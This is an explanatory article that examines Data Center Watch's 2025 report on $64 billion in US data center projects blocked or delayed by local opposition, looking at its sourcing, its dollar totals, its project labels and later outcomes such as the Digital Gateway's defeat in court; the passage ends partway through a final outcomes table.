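# Data Center Watch's 2025 report on $64 billion in blocked or delayed data center projects

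## Who made the report, and how did they gather the data?

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* is a spring 2025 report on local opposition to data centers in the United States. Data Center Watch is a research project of 10a Labs, an American company that works on the security of AI systems. Its researchers counted $18 billion in projects blocked over two years and another $46 billion delayed, all "in the face of opposition from residents and activist groups". They also found 142 activist groups in 24 states, and argued that the resistance came from both Republicans and Democrats. The dollar figures are investments developers had publicly planned, not money anyone had spent or lost.

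### Data centers and local permission

A data center is a large building, or a group of buildings, that holds servers, data storage and networking equipment. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) attributes the growing demand for data centers to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), cryptocurrency and cloud storage. AI requires servers both to train a model and to run it for users.

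The industry measures a data center by the power it draws, in megawatts (MW). S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) put US data centers' total demand for utility power at 82.3 gigawatts (82,300 MW) for 2026, 28 percent more than in 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the biggest American technology companies to spend roughly $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP, and named permitting rules and political opposition among the tightening constraints.

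Towns and counties issue most of the permits, so even a supportive White House has limited control over delays, as Data Center Watch pointed out. The approvals a developer needs depend on the zoning, the local rules on how owners may use their land. Where the zoning already allows data centers "by right", the main hurdle is approval of a site plan, which shows the layout of the buildings. By-right use is becoming less common in some places. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, had recently abolished it when the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) wrote about the report.

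Elsewhere the developer has to ask for a rezoning, a special use permit (also called a conditional use permit), or both. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 05/16/2025* (2025), STACK Infrastructure needed both for its Bristow Campus in Prince William County, Virginia, because the 58 acres it wanted were zoned for farming.

A planning or zoning commission usually holds a hearing and votes first. On a rezoning, its vote is normally only advice to the elected city council or county board. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission voted narrowly against a $750 million campus in July 2024, and the city council approved the zoning two months later. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission itself refused a permit, and the developer won it on appeal to the council after five months. Either body can also postpone a vote, sometimes more than once.

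A project can still face obstacles after the elected board approves it. The Fort Worth developer still had to submit a site plan and settle questions about city water rules. A large data center may also need a new substation and transmission lines, and in Virginia a state regulator, the State Corporation Commission, rules on those. Opponents can also sue over how a board handled a rezoning, as several groups did in Prince William County.

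Data Center Watch's *Briefing 11/14/2025* (2025) describes another tool, available under Kansas law, that neighbors used against a $12 billion campus in Kansas City, Kansas. Their protest petition meant the local government could approve the rezoning only by a supermajority. The vote on the northern part of the site fell short. The southern part was approved only after eight people withdrew their signatures. Two plaintiffs then sued, alleging that the developer and its law firm had helped engineer the withdrawals.

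A local government can also temporarily stop accepting new projects. Coweta County, Georgia, adopted a 180-day moratorium in 2025 while it reviewed its zoning code. A proposed $17 billion campus was pending at the time.

A vote doesn't always settle a project's fate, because a developer who loses can keep pursuing the project and one who wins can spend the next year in court. Data Center Watch labeled a project "blocked" if local authorities had refused it or the developer had withdrawn it under local pressure, and "delayed" if the developer was still seeking approval on a disrupted schedule.

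### Data Center Watch and 10a Labs

Data Center Watch's parent company, 10a Labs, described itself in a job posting, *Security Engineer*, as an applied research and AI security firm that detects abuse of AI systems, gathers threat intelligence and does red teaming (attacking a client's system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Built In's company profile, *10a Labs*, lists 28 employees. Data Center Watch's own name sounds a bit like that of an activist group, as Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* remarked.

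10a Labs describes its clients as "AI unicorns, Fortune 10 companies, and U.S. tech leaders". A unicorn is a private start-up valued at more than a billion dollars, and the Fortune 10 are the ten American companies with the largest revenues. A more recent posting, 10a Labs' *Data Center Watch Fellow*, adds "frontier AI labs", the developers of the most capable models. These descriptions show that 10a Labs sells its services to the kind of company that needs data centers, but they don't name any clients. It is unknown whether Amazon, for example, which is behind three of the 16 projects in the report, is one of them.

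Robert McKenzie, a former adjunct professor of international and public affairs at Columbia University, founded Data Center Watch. He told Haughley that coverage of the subject had been "very specific, anecdotal" and that nobody had pulled the cases together (*Data Center Construction Boom Faces Local Resistance In 28 States*, The Epoch Times, mid-2025). The lead analyst is Miquel Vila, whom Fortune (2026) describes as a supply chain and political risk analyst at 10a Labs.

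Data Center Watch's homepage once described a consulting firm that helped its clients judge political risks. A later version calls it a "boutique research firm" and a research project of 10a Labs, and says its research "is objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan". That wording was in place before the project released its report on the second half of 2025, which Data Center Watch's *Briefing 05/01/2026* (2026) announced. The new description no longer mentions clients, but the homepage still offers weekly updates on "the political risks facing American data center projects", which is the point of view of someone with a project to protect.

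In *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Tech Policy Press, August 2026), Jackson and Totoni cite the fellowship posting as an example of "the language of intelligence gathering". The posting asks for "open-source and targeted research" on sources such as social media, forums and news outlets. They mention it right after describing a conference speaker who compared promoting data centers to counter-insurgency work in Iraq and Afghanistan. A Data Center Watch representative told them that the project has no recruiting or HR functions separate from those of 10a Labs.

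The posting describes a fairly ordinary job in open-source research, which involves reading public material and writing it up. It pays undergraduates $25 an hour and graduate students $32.50, for up to 20 hours a week. A reporter covering the same disputes would read much of the same material. Jackson and Totoni do not allege that the project's figures are wrong, or that a developer has used its research against residents. The residents may still reasonably mind that a company with technology firms as clients is reading their Facebook groups.

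Data Center Watch also sells its research. It priced its report on the second quarter of 2025 at $2,500. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* offers a 36-page analysis of the second half of that year, with the price available on request. Its *Q1 2026* follows the same pattern, with a free summary and the project-level data for sale.

A firm that sells information about political risk benefits when the risk looks large, which is a reason to be wary of broad categories and of a headline figure that adds a five-month delay to an outright cancellation. There is little reason to suspect invented cases, because the developers who might buy such a report know their own projects and would notice. Opponents of data centers can also use a big number. MediaJustice (2025), which campaigns against data centers in the South, cites Data Center Watch in a passage on ways to slow or block a project.

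The $64 billion report is also easier to check than its successors, because Data Center Watch published it for free and listed all 16 projects, so anyone can compare the entries with local records.

### Sources and scope

Data Center Watch had to find its cases one at a time because no public registry lists the data centers now under review by local planning boards. Even the number already running in the United States is uncertain. Haughley found estimates of 2,483, 3,761 and 5,426.

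Its researchers identified 28 states where the four hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had projects above 50 MW in planning or development. They then looked for groups, officials and disputes within those states. They used these criteria to choose states but did not strictly apply them to individual projects, so the list includes a blocked project near Richmond, Virginia, with a planned capacity of exactly 50 MW, and many developers that are not hyperscalers. They did not search the other 22 states, so the report cannot show that there was no opposition there. Haughley's article places the 142 groups "across 28 states", but Data Center Watch searched 28 states and found groups in 24.

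The researchers used local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. Many of the links in Data Center Watch's PDF version of the report lead to newspapers, from the *New York Times* to the Culpeper *Star-Exponent*, and others lead to the trade press, a county planning document and Facebook posts. A few lead to parties in the disputes. The link about organized opposition to a project in Fauquier County, Virginia, goes to the Piedmont Environmental Council, which helped create the state's main coalition for restricting data centers. The link about an appeal in Prince William County goes to the American Battlefield Trust, which joined in filing it. These are good sources for what opponents did, but weaker ones for why a developer gave up.

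McKenzie acknowledged to Haughley that the report's tally was incomplete because it relied on public statements, town hall meetings, press releases and media coverage. It would miss a developer who quietly dropped a site after a private talk with county officials. Data Center Watch warned that some figures were estimates and might change, and that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape" in which power supply, regulation, economic incentives and the wider market also play a part. The report did not assess the merits of the activists' concerns.

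Exponent says Data Center Watch compiled the report with both human analysts and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but the use of language models is unconfirmed. Data Center Watch doesn't mention them in its own account of its method, and McKenzie spoke to Haughley only of Google searches. The claim is plausible for a company in the AI business, and the fellowship posting lists familiarity with "research automation tools" among the skills it asks for. But Exponent is not a very reliable source on this report. It also wrote that local groups had not opposed several of the large projects on the blocked list, although all six blocked entries describe objections from residents. To support this, it quoted a sentence from the report that only explains how to count a developer's second proposal at a nearby site.

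### Release date and period covered

Data Center Watch put no publication date on the report, but a release between late April and mid-May 2025 fits the evidence best. The images on the report's web page date from late April, and Exponent described "a new report" on 15 May. Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data Center Development Nationwide* covered it the same month. The PDF dates from 11 June, so it must be a later upload. Haughley dates the report to March, probably because its status notes on the delayed projects read "as of March 2025".

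Data Center Watch has described the period that the $64 billion covers in more than one way. The report gives a "research timeline" of May 2024 to March 2025, but its text refers to projects blocked or delayed over "the last two years", which Haughley takes to mean March 2023 to March 2025. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update*, whose coverage starts in late March 2025, describes the earlier disruptions as tracked "since 2023", in effect from 2023 through the first quarter of 2025.

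The research timeline must be the months in which the researchers worked, and the two years must be the period they studied, because the report includes events from before the timeline began. An Oregon port authority canceled a project in July 2023, ten months before the start of the timeline, and Santa Clara's planning commission refused one in March 2024. One entry dates back even further, to a deferral in Fairfax County, Virginia, in November 2022, although the developer filed again in 2024 and the dispute was still going on in 2025.

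Researchers who began in May 2024 could follow that summer's disputes as they happened, but they had to reconstruct those of 2023 from old news coverage and probably missed more of them. Data Center Watch later reported $98 billion of disrupted projects for the second quarter of 2025 alone, more than for all the earlier quarters together. Part of that increase may have come from closer tracking, so comparing it with the earlier $64 billion may overstate the trend.

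## How do 16 projects add up to $64 billion?

Data Center Watch listed 16 projects, labeled each one blocked or delayed, and added up the dollar values it had for 13 of them. The addition is correct, but three projects account for most of the total, which depends heavily on where their values came from.

A project counts as blocked if a refusal or a withdrawal has "definitively halted" it. It counts as delayed if its developer is still seeking approval but has faced a longer regulatory review, a temporary permit denial, a lawsuit, or opposition strong enough to make the developer change or postpone its plans. A delay has no minimum length.

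Data Center Watch changes a blocked project's label to delayed if the developer revives it. If a developer withdraws a project and proposes something similar at a different site nearby, Data Center Watch counts the new proposal as a separate project.

| Place | Developer | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | Tract | $14 billion | Blocked |
| Peculiar, Missouri | Diode Ventures | $1.5 billion | Blocked |
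| Chesterton, Indiana | Provident Realty Advisors | $1.3 billion | Blocked |
| Richmond (Henrico County), Virginia | DC Blox | $500 million | Blocked |
| Catlett Station (Fauquier County), Virginia | Headwaters Site Development | $400 million | Blocked |
| Cascade Locks, Oregon | Roundhouse Digital Infrastructure | $100 million | Blocked |
| Prince William County, Virginia (Digital Gateway) | QTS and Compass Datacenters | $24.7 billion | Delayed |
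| Culpeper County, Virginia | Culpeper Acquisitions | $12 billion | Delayed |
| King George County, Virginia | Amazon | $6 billion | Delayed |
| Midlothian (Powhatan County), Virginia | Province Group | $3 billion | Delayed |
| Fort Worth, Texas | WUSF 5 Rock Creek East | $750 million | Delayed |
| Alexandria (Fairfax County), Virginia | Starwood Capital Group | $165 million | Delayed |
| Santa Clara, California | GI Partners | $79 million | Delayed |
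| Warrenton, Virginia | Amazon | Undisclosed | Delayed |
| Burns Harbor, Indiana | Provident Realty Advisors | Undisclosed | Delayed |
| Manassas (Prince William County), Virginia | Amazon | Undisclosed | Delayed |

The six blocked projects come to $17.8 billion, which Data Center Watch rounded up to $18 billion. The seven delayed projects with a stated value come to about $46.7 billion, which it rounded down to $46 billion. The unrounded total is about $64.5 billion.

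### Where the money is

Tract's project west of Phoenix, the Digital Gateway and the Culpeper County campus make up 79 percent of the $64 billion. Tract prepares very large sites on which other companies can build data centers, and its Phoenix-area project is 79 percent of the blocked value. The Digital Gateway, a planned 2,100-acre data center corridor near Manassas National Battlefield Park, is 53 percent of the delayed value. The median stated value is $1.3 billion, and the seven smallest add up to about $3.3 billion, or 5 percent of the total.

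Virginia has nine of the 16 projects and about 73 percent of the total value. It accounts for 98 percent of the $46 billion in delayed projects but 5 percent of the $18 billion in blocked projects. Most of the blocked value comes from one project in Arizona.

The dollar total is a poor guide to how far opposition had spread. The list of places, which covers seven states, is a better one. The smaller disputes may still have been important to the towns that had them.

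### Testing the labels

Three of the delayed projects had already won their main local votes by March 2025, when Data Center Watch last checked on them. Powhatan County approved the Province Group campus by 3 votes to 2 in October 2024, three months after its planning commission put off a decision. The city councils in Fort Worth and Santa Clara had also sided with the developers.

The label is defensible in Fort Worth, where the developer still needed approval for a site plan, and less so in Powhatan, where the utility still had to add a substation and power lines. In Santa Clara, the label describes something that had already ended. The planning commission had originally refused the project there even though its members voted 3–2 in favor, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Towne's *Council Approves Data Center In Spite of Planning Commission Objection* reports that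 city staff pointed out that only five of the seven commissioners were present. Presumably the project needed four votes and fell one short.

Without these three projects, the total would fall by $3.8 billion, to about $60.7 billion. Starwood's project in Fairfax County also had the county board's approval but was waiting for a state ruling on a substation and transmission lines. Removing it as well would lower the total by less than $0.2 billion.

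In November 2024, DC Blox withdrew its plan for 195,000 square feet of data center space near Richmond. In February 2025, it announced a 65,000-square-foot building for the same site. Data Center Watch lists the project as blocked, although its own rule counts revived projects as delayed. Reclassifying it would move $500 million from blocked to delayed without changing the total. The blocked label is defensible if the smaller building counts as a different project, but the rules don't cover a different project on the same land.

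Burns Harbor, by contrast, is labeled delayed but fits the definition of blocked. Provident withdrew its petition in October 2024 after sustained opposition and had filed nothing new by March 2025. Data Center Watch chose that label because the company planned to come back with a modified proposal. The project has no stated value, so the label doesn't affect the dollar figures.

A larger sum, $12 billion, depends on whether the Culpeper campus counts as delayed or blocked. The county's planning commission unanimously rejected the project in June 2024, and the developer then asked the county board to hold off on its own vote. Nine months later, Data Center Watch described the project as inactive, which doesn't easily fit with a developer who "is still working" toward approval. If Culpeper counted as blocked, the split would be about $30 billion blocked and $35 billion delayed. The "delayed"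 label is defensible, since the board had never voted, but the headline split is much less firm than the total.

The biggest choice is how to count Tract's Project Range, a $14 billion plan for as many as 30 buildings on about 1,000 acres in Buckeye. Tract withdrew the plan in May 2024. In August it announced that it had bought 2,069 acres elsewhere in Buckeye, where it planned a $20 billion data center park, this time with the mayor's support, as AZ Big Media reported. Under the rule on nearby sites, the park is a separate project, so the full $14 billion for Project Range stays in the blocked column. If Tract simply moved its investment to the new site, that $14 billion should be removed, which would reduce the total for blocked projects to $3.8 billion and for the whole list to $50.5 billion.

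The evidence on whether Tract moved its investment is mixed. Data Center Dynamics reported that Buckeye's planning commission had backed rezoning the larger site in February 2024, about three months before Tract gave up Project Range, so the company might well have built both. But Tract's chief executive told the publication that the company was going ahead with other Phoenix-area sites "instead". The safest reading is that opponents stopped a data center campus at one location, and that the region may not have lost any investment.

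Exponent misread the rule on nearby sites when it claimed that several large blocked projects had no local opposition. Tract is the clearest example of a developer on the blocked list moving to a nearby site, and Project Range had many opponents.

### Where the dollar values come from

The largest number on the list, $24.7 billion for the Digital Gateway, comes from property values in a county tax estimate, not from a developer. Data Center Watch's PDF links the entry to Prince William County's *PW Digital Gateway* (2022), a file of official comments on the proposal. In it, Tim Leclerc of the county's finance department estimated how much tax the development would bring in. He assumed 27.6 million square feet of data centers, built over 20 years, and valued the real estate at $10.4 billion, the computers at $11.5 billion, and the furniture and fixtures at $2.8 billion, all in 2022 dollars.

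Leclerc had little confidence in the result. He wrote that "there is not enough information to properly build this model", and that square footage is a bad basis for valuing data centers because they lease power rather than space.

Others have used much higher figures for Digital Gateway. Before the county board approved the rezoning in December 2023, its chair spoke of $40 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Rezoning for PW Digital Gateway Data Centers Approved*. More recently, CRE Daily's *QTS Walks Away From Virginia’s Digital Gateway* put the projected investment at roughly $100 billion. The total for all the projects would be about $80 billion using the chair's figure, or about $140 billion using CRE Daily's.

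The values on the list also don't seem to measure the same thing. Leclerc's estimate works out to about $900 per square foot. Data Center Dynamics reported that the Culpeper campus would have 4.6 million square feet, so its $12 billion value is about $2,600 per square foot. Project Range comes to $2,500. At Culpeper's rate, the Digital Gateway alone would be worth about $72 billion, more than the total for the whole list.

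Two of the lowest values on the list are property prices. One is the $79 million GI Partners paid in 2021 for three buildings in Santa Clara, only one of which it planned to replace with the data center (Malone Méndez, 2026, *Data center developer buys Santa Clara buildings in $100M deal*). The projects near Richmond and in Powhatan County both have stated values of $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, the 72 MW planned in Santa Clara would cost about $720 million, nine times the listed value.

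The $165 million for Starwood's project is what the firm paid for the 34-acre site in 2022, according to Cornfield (2026), in *Starwood Advances 226K-SF Data Center in Fairfax County, Va*. But Data Center Watch listed the Warrenton investment as undisclosed, even though it mentioned that Amazon's plot there was worth $39 million. Leaving out the Starwood and Santa Clara property prices would lower the total by about $0.2 billion. Replacing them with construction budgets would raise it, by more than $0.6 billion for Santa Clara alone.

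The three missing values also make the total too low. Amazon's Warrenton building would be slightly larger than the one DC Blox first planned near Richmond, so half a billion dollars is a fair guess for its value. Provident valued its other Indiana project at $1.3 billion. Together, the three projects would probably add a few billion dollars, which is small compared with the uncertainty over the Digital Gateway.

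Removing Project Range and the three projects that had won their main votes would lower the total to about $47 billion. Keeping every project and using the latest figure for the Digital Gateway would give three times that. The $64 billion is a reasonable sum of the values available at the time, but it is not precise enough for differences of a few billion dollars to be meaningful.

### Delays, losses and ordinary cancellations

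Data Center Watch counted a project's full value however long the delay lasted, so the $64 billion total doesn't distinguish short delays from long ones. A Santa Clara data center that could open in 2028 at the earliest was delayed by five months, while opposition had held up Starwood's project, on and off, for more than two years.

Developers also would not have spent most of this money soon. In Prince William County's model, only about a tenth of the Digital Gateway's floor space is built after four years of construction, which corresponds to roughly $2.4 billion of the $24.7 billion. The project's developers spoke of a ten-year build-out, and Tract expected Project Range to take 15 to 18 years. A delay to projects like these postpones a long series of investments, many of which the developer might have changed or dropped anyway.

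It is also hard to know what would have happened without the opposition. Data Center Watch warned against blaming opposition alone and said that "Each project's circumstances must be individually assessed". In its account of Project Range, its largest blocked project, residents pressed the local authorities not to approve it. ABC15's *$14 billion West Valley data center project request withdrawn* instead describes pushback from Goodyear and Buckeye staff, who considered the project incompatible with the planned use of the land. The site was meant for housing and had neighborhoods around it, so the staff might have objected even if no resident had.

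Many planned data centers are never built, regardless of local opposition. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, measures how many, using construction industry records going back to 2003. It counts a project as abandoned if it spent at least four years in planning without starting construction. Of 1,711 data center projects, 33 percent met that test. The rate was similar, at 30 percent, among the 169 projects worth more than $250 million. The abandonment rate ranged from about 20 to 45 percent from year to year.

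That rate can't simply be subtracted from the $18 billion, because it includes projects that local opposition killed, but it gives a sense of scale. Brandsaas and colleagues put the value of new data center plans in 2024 at almost $300 billion. If 30 percent of that value were abandoned, as with earlier large projects, about $90 billion of that year's plans would never be built. The $17.8 billion that Data Center Watch counted as blocked over two years is about a fifth of that. The comparison is rough, since the abandonment rate is based on the number of projects rather than their dollar value, but it suggests that known local defeats were a modest part of the industry's normal losses in this period.

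A tracker that relies on public announcements may also include an unusual share of weak projects. The research firm SemiAnalysis made this criticism of Sightline Climate, whose data were the basis for widely repeated claims that half of the US data center capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argued that Sightline probably follows large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. They also argued that opposition often stops speculative rezonings but rarely slows projects that are funded and under way. SemiAnalysis sells a competing database of data centers, so it has a reason to criticize Sightline's, but its point about selection is sound.

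It partly applies to Data Center Watch's list. Project Range and the Culpeper campus were still rezoning requests, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put Compass's later withdrawal from the Digital Gateway in the same speculative group. These three projects make up 79 percent of the total. Several smaller entries were further along. Amazon already owned land in King George County and had a performance agreement with the county, and in Warrenton it had a plot and an approved site plan. Opposition held up those projects too, but they account for less than a tenth of the $64 billion.

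## What happened to the projects on the list?

The Digital Gateway, the most valuable project on the list, failed in July 2026. Tract gave up its first site west of Phoenix and won approval for a larger one nearby. The Culpeper campus was dormant when Data Center Watch described it in March 2025. Some of the smaller disputes involved other steps, including a recall election and a change to a town's zoning code.

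### The Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway project began in late 2020, when landowners and homeowners told members of the Prince William County board that they were interested in selling to data center developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). The board took up the idea in July 2021. In November 2022 it amended its comprehensive plan, the county's long-term guide to land use, to allow data centers along Pageland Lane, next to the Manassas battlefield.

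Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board at the time, wanted the county to depend less on taxing homes. She told Northern Virginia Magazine that the county's budget projected about $65 million in data center revenue for fiscal 2020 and about $550 million for fiscal 2027. None of that revenue comes from the Digital Gateway, which was never built.

Opponents objected to the project's scale and location. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council estimated that it would need 3 to 6 gigawatts of power, and said the plans showed 14 substations. David Duncan, head of the American Battlefield Trust, said some of the land was part of what the National Park Service defines as the core battlefield.

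Compass and QTS still needed rezonings, and the vote on those undid the project. Judge Stuart Raphael's opinion in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley* (2026) gives a detailed account. The developers asked for three rezonings, which together allowed up to 37 data centers with about 22 million square feet of floor space. The planning commission and the county's staff both recommended that the board deny all three, the staff partly because the developers had not submitted the buildings' footprints.

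The board scheduled its hearing for December 12, 2023. State law required it to advertise the hearing in a newspaper twice, at least six days apart, and a county rule required at least five days between the second ad and the hearing. The board's clerk sent an ad to the *Washington Post* on November 20, to run on November 28 and December 5. The newspaper replied that the ad would cost $7,509.48 and that the clerk had to confirm it by 3 p.m. the next day. She didn't, and the November 28 ad never ran.

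The county then ran ads on December 2, 5 and 9. Only the first and last were at least six days apart, and the last ran three days before the hearing. Residents also could not read the proposed ordinances until December 7, after the first two ads had run.

The board knew about the problem with the notice. A lawyer for some residents had written the day before the hearing to threaten a lawsuit, and Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone until the county had given proper notice. The board voted 5–3 against postponing. During the more than 17 hours of public comment that followed, the developers submitted revised commitments that staff had no time to vet thoroughly. Weir's motion to deny the rezonings failed on a 4–4 tie. Supervisor Victor Angry's motion to approve them passed 4–3, with one abstention, and the meeting ended 27 hours after it began.

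Two groups of residents sued, and two judges on the same county court reached opposite results. In October 2024, Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed one suit. She found that the timing of the ads broke the rules but that the newspaper was to blame, which excused the county under state law. In the other suit, Judge Kimberly Irving thought the question of fault needed a trial, which she held in June 2025. She found the county at fault and ruled the rezonings void that August, according to Potomac Local (2026). When Data Center Watch wrote its status note in March 2025, the most recent ruling on the rezonings was Hudson's dismissal, which favored the developers.

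The Virginia Court of Appeals at first put Irving's ruling on hold, which would have let construction start. But on November 17, 2025, it barred construction until the appeal was over, as InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center builders barred from beginning construction* reported. On March 31, 2026, it unanimously upheld Irving's decision. It also held that residents who had known about the hearing, and even spoken at it, could still sue over the ads. The ruling was about public notice, so it did not settle whether data centers belonged next to the battlefield.

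A county that loses over a faulty ad can run a correct one and vote again. But Prince William's board had a new chair, Deshundra Jefferson, a critic of the project who had beaten Wheeler in a primary (The Washington Times, 2026). In mid-April the board voted not to appeal, and the vote was unanimous according to American Battlefield Trust's *A Win for Historic Manassas Battlefield and Nearby Residents*.

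Compass Datacenters gave up two weeks later, blaming "recent legal actions and compounding regulatory hurdles" in its *Statement Regarding Digital Gateway Project* (2026). QTS carried on alone at the Virginia Supreme Court until July 2, when it withdrew its petition and terminated the project.

Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation told Northern Virginia Magazine that the Digital Gateway failed because of public opposition and elected officials' respect for that opposition. She is probably right. A clerk's missed deadline for an ad gave the courts a reason to void the rezonings, but residents paid lawyers to pursue the issue, and a friendlier board could have held the vote again. Merritt's claim that voters had removed the board members who supported the project is too broad, because Angry, one of those supporters, was still on the board in April 2026.

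The defeat does not stop another developer from asking to rezone the same land. All Virginia News reported that the 2022 plan amendment still stands. Residents had sued over that as well, and lost. QTS is also still building elsewhere in Virginia. Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026) mentions investments of $5 billion in central Virginia alone.

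### Tract's two sites near Phoenix

Tract's Project Range was on a "county island", a piece of unincorporated land within Buckeye's planning area, so Maricopa County handled the rezoning. The neighboring cities of Goodyear and Buckeye could only object, and they did, as did residents. Tract applied in November 2023. By May 2, 2024, its chief legal officer had asked the county to withdraw all four applications, according to The Real Deal's *Tract drops 14b plan to build data centers outside Phoenix* (2024).

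Three months later, on August 6, the Buckeye city council unanimously approved a development agreement for the same company's $20 billion campus at a different site, west of the municipal airport, as reported in ABC15's *20 billion data center campus gets green light in Buckeye*. The city also amended its general plan to create a "Buckeye Tech Corridor" for the campus. It agreed to reimburse Tract for up to $50 million of public infrastructure, but only after the campus had generated $60 million in revenue for the city.

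In return, Tract committed $15 million toward a highway interchange and $3.5 million toward a temporary public safety facility, according to AZBEX's *Tract planning 1700 acre Buckeye data center campus*. Tract would also have to build its own water campus if it needed the city's water.

Both sites had been intended for housing. People already lived around Project Range, but construction had never begun on the community planned for the newer site. Buckeye's mayor called that plan outdated and presented the data centers as an economic strategy to replace it. The city staff who had objected to Project Range as a poor fit for its land evidently did not oppose data centers everywhere.

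The replacement has approval but seems far from complete. Tract had not submitted a site plan when the council voted. Almost two years later, Schutte (2026), in *Buckeye’s Next Growth Wave May Not be Rooftops, but Megawatts*, still described the campus as planned and said Tract was working with the local utility on its power supply. The full design has as many as 40 data centers and 20 million square feet, more than three times the floor space of Project Range. Tract expects to build it in phases over many years.

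### Culpeper County

The $12 billion Culpeper campus never reached a final vote. Culpeper Acquisitions wanted to rezone 426 acres at Brandy Station to light industrial use and build nine multi-story buildings there, according to Data Center Dynamics' *County planners recommend denial of Brandy Station data center campus*. Opponents wanted to keep the area rural and worried about the effect on Culpeper Battlefields State Park.

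The planning commission voted against the project on June 12, 2024. The developer then asked the county board to wait, and the application was still inactive in March 2025. A developer has little reason to force a vote it expects to lose, and opponents can't be sure they have won until the board votes.

County policy also gives the developer a reason to wait. Culpeper County consolidated five technology zones into one 950-acre zone for data centers to avoid running power lines all over the county. It said it intended to limit expansion elsewhere, and Brandy Station appears to be outside the zone.

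### Elections and zoning codes

Opponents elsewhere on the list changed the officials or the rules. Data Center Watch's accounts of the following four disputes run to March 2025.

Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, got the quickest result. In June 2023 they recalled two port authority officials who had backed a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project the next month. The voters were worried about higher utility rates and doubted the credibility of the developer, Roundhouse Digital Infrastructure. (Data Center Watch's summary calls the company "Roadhouse Digital", but its entry for the project has the right name.)

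Amazon was in a stronger position in King George County, Virginia, which approved its $6 billion project in December 2023, along with a performance agreement and a tax abatement. But voters had just elected a new board, which took over within weeks and decided to renegotiate. At a meeting in March 2024, the board's chair, T.C. Collins, accused Amazon of hiring a company "to dig up dirt on people" and said the county was "ready to go to war".

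In April the board voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land, which could have returned the land to agricultural use. The county also wanted better infrastructure and wider buffers around the site. A year later the county and Amazon were still disputing issues including whether the county had to honor the original agreement. The threat of rezoning had given the county leverage but had not ended the project.

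In Warrenton, Virginia, Amazon proposed a 220,000-square-foot data center on 42 acres. More than 500 people went to a town council meeting about it in 2023, and nearly 130 of them spoke against it, including the actor Robert Duvall. The town granted a special use permit anyway, and in April 2024 its staff approved the site plan with 27 conditions.

Citizens for Fauquier County, a local group, sued over the permit, over emails that the town had withheld, and over its own right to appeal to the town's zoning board. A court order in one of these cases stalled the project for at least a year.

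Meanwhile, every council member who had supported the data center and ran for reelection lost. Data Center Watch's summary attributes all of these defeats to the November 2024 election, but its longer entry says they began in 2023 and the last supporters lost in 2024. Data Center Watch thought the new council, made up entirely of opponents, had a mandate to block the project. That may be optimistic, because the council had inherited a permit and an approved site plan, and in March 2025 the court order was delaying Amazon more than the election was.

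These three cases suggest that an election helps opponents most before a developer has its approvals. After that, a new board may have to renegotiate or wait for the courts. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the Digital Gateway also fits the pattern. Its new board could let the project end only because a court had already voided the rezonings.

Peculiar, Missouri, instead removed data centers from its zoning code. Residents had formed a group called "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" to oppose Diode Ventures' $1.5 billion project, mostly because of its appearance, noise and effect on property values. In August 2024 the town's board of aldermen sent the proposal back to the planning commission, which announced the ordinance changing the code in October. The change is harder to get around than a refusal, since another developer with a better design would first have to get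 the code changed again.

### The other nine

The remaining projects are mostly smaller. Their statuses below are from March 2025 unless the table gives a later year, and developers may since have built, revived or dropped some of them.

| Place | How the dispute went | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Chesterton, Indiana | Provident withdrew in June 2024 after the town council began to reconsider the scale and location | Withdrawn |
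| Richmond, Virginia | Planning commission deferred the plan in July 2024; DC Blox withdrew it in November | Smaller building planned on the same site, with no rezoning needed |
| Catlett Station, Virginia | Headwaters withdrew on July 18, 2024, before a planning commission hearing | Withdrawn |
| Midlothian, Virginia | County board approved the plan 3–2 on October 28, 2024 | Approved; still needs a substation and power lines |
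| Fort Worth, Texas | City council approved the zoning on September 12, 2024, against its commission's advice | Zoning approved; site plan still to come |
| Alexandria, Virginia | Planning commission deferred the plan in November 2022; Starwood filed again in 2024 and won the county board's approval | Moving ahead (2026) |
| Santa Clara, California | City council approved the permit on August 29, 2024, after an appeal | Approved; buildings sold to a data center developer (2026) |
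| Burns Harbor, Indiana | Provident withdrew its petition on October 2, 2024 | No new proposal |
| Manassas, Virginia | Planning commission voted 6–1 against Amazon on June 26, 2024 | Hearing before the county board postponed twice, with no new date |

The 2026 entries come from two articles on the projects' property deals. Cornfield reported that Starwood was advancing its data center, and Malone Méndez reported the $100 million sale in Santa Clara.

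Provident appears twice because it ran into trouble in two Indiana towns within a few months. After giving up on Chesterton, it spent the summer of 2024 trying to win over Burns Harbor, where residents came to repeated hearings to oppose it.

### Counting the outcomes

The 16 projects fall into four groups by latest status. For 12 of the projects, the latest status is from March 2025, so the count is provisional.

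| Outcome | Projects | Number | Stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Digital Gateway, Peculiar, Chesterton, Catlett Station, Cascade Locks | 5 | $28.0 billion |
| Moved or reduced | Tract, Richmond | 2 | $14.5 billion |
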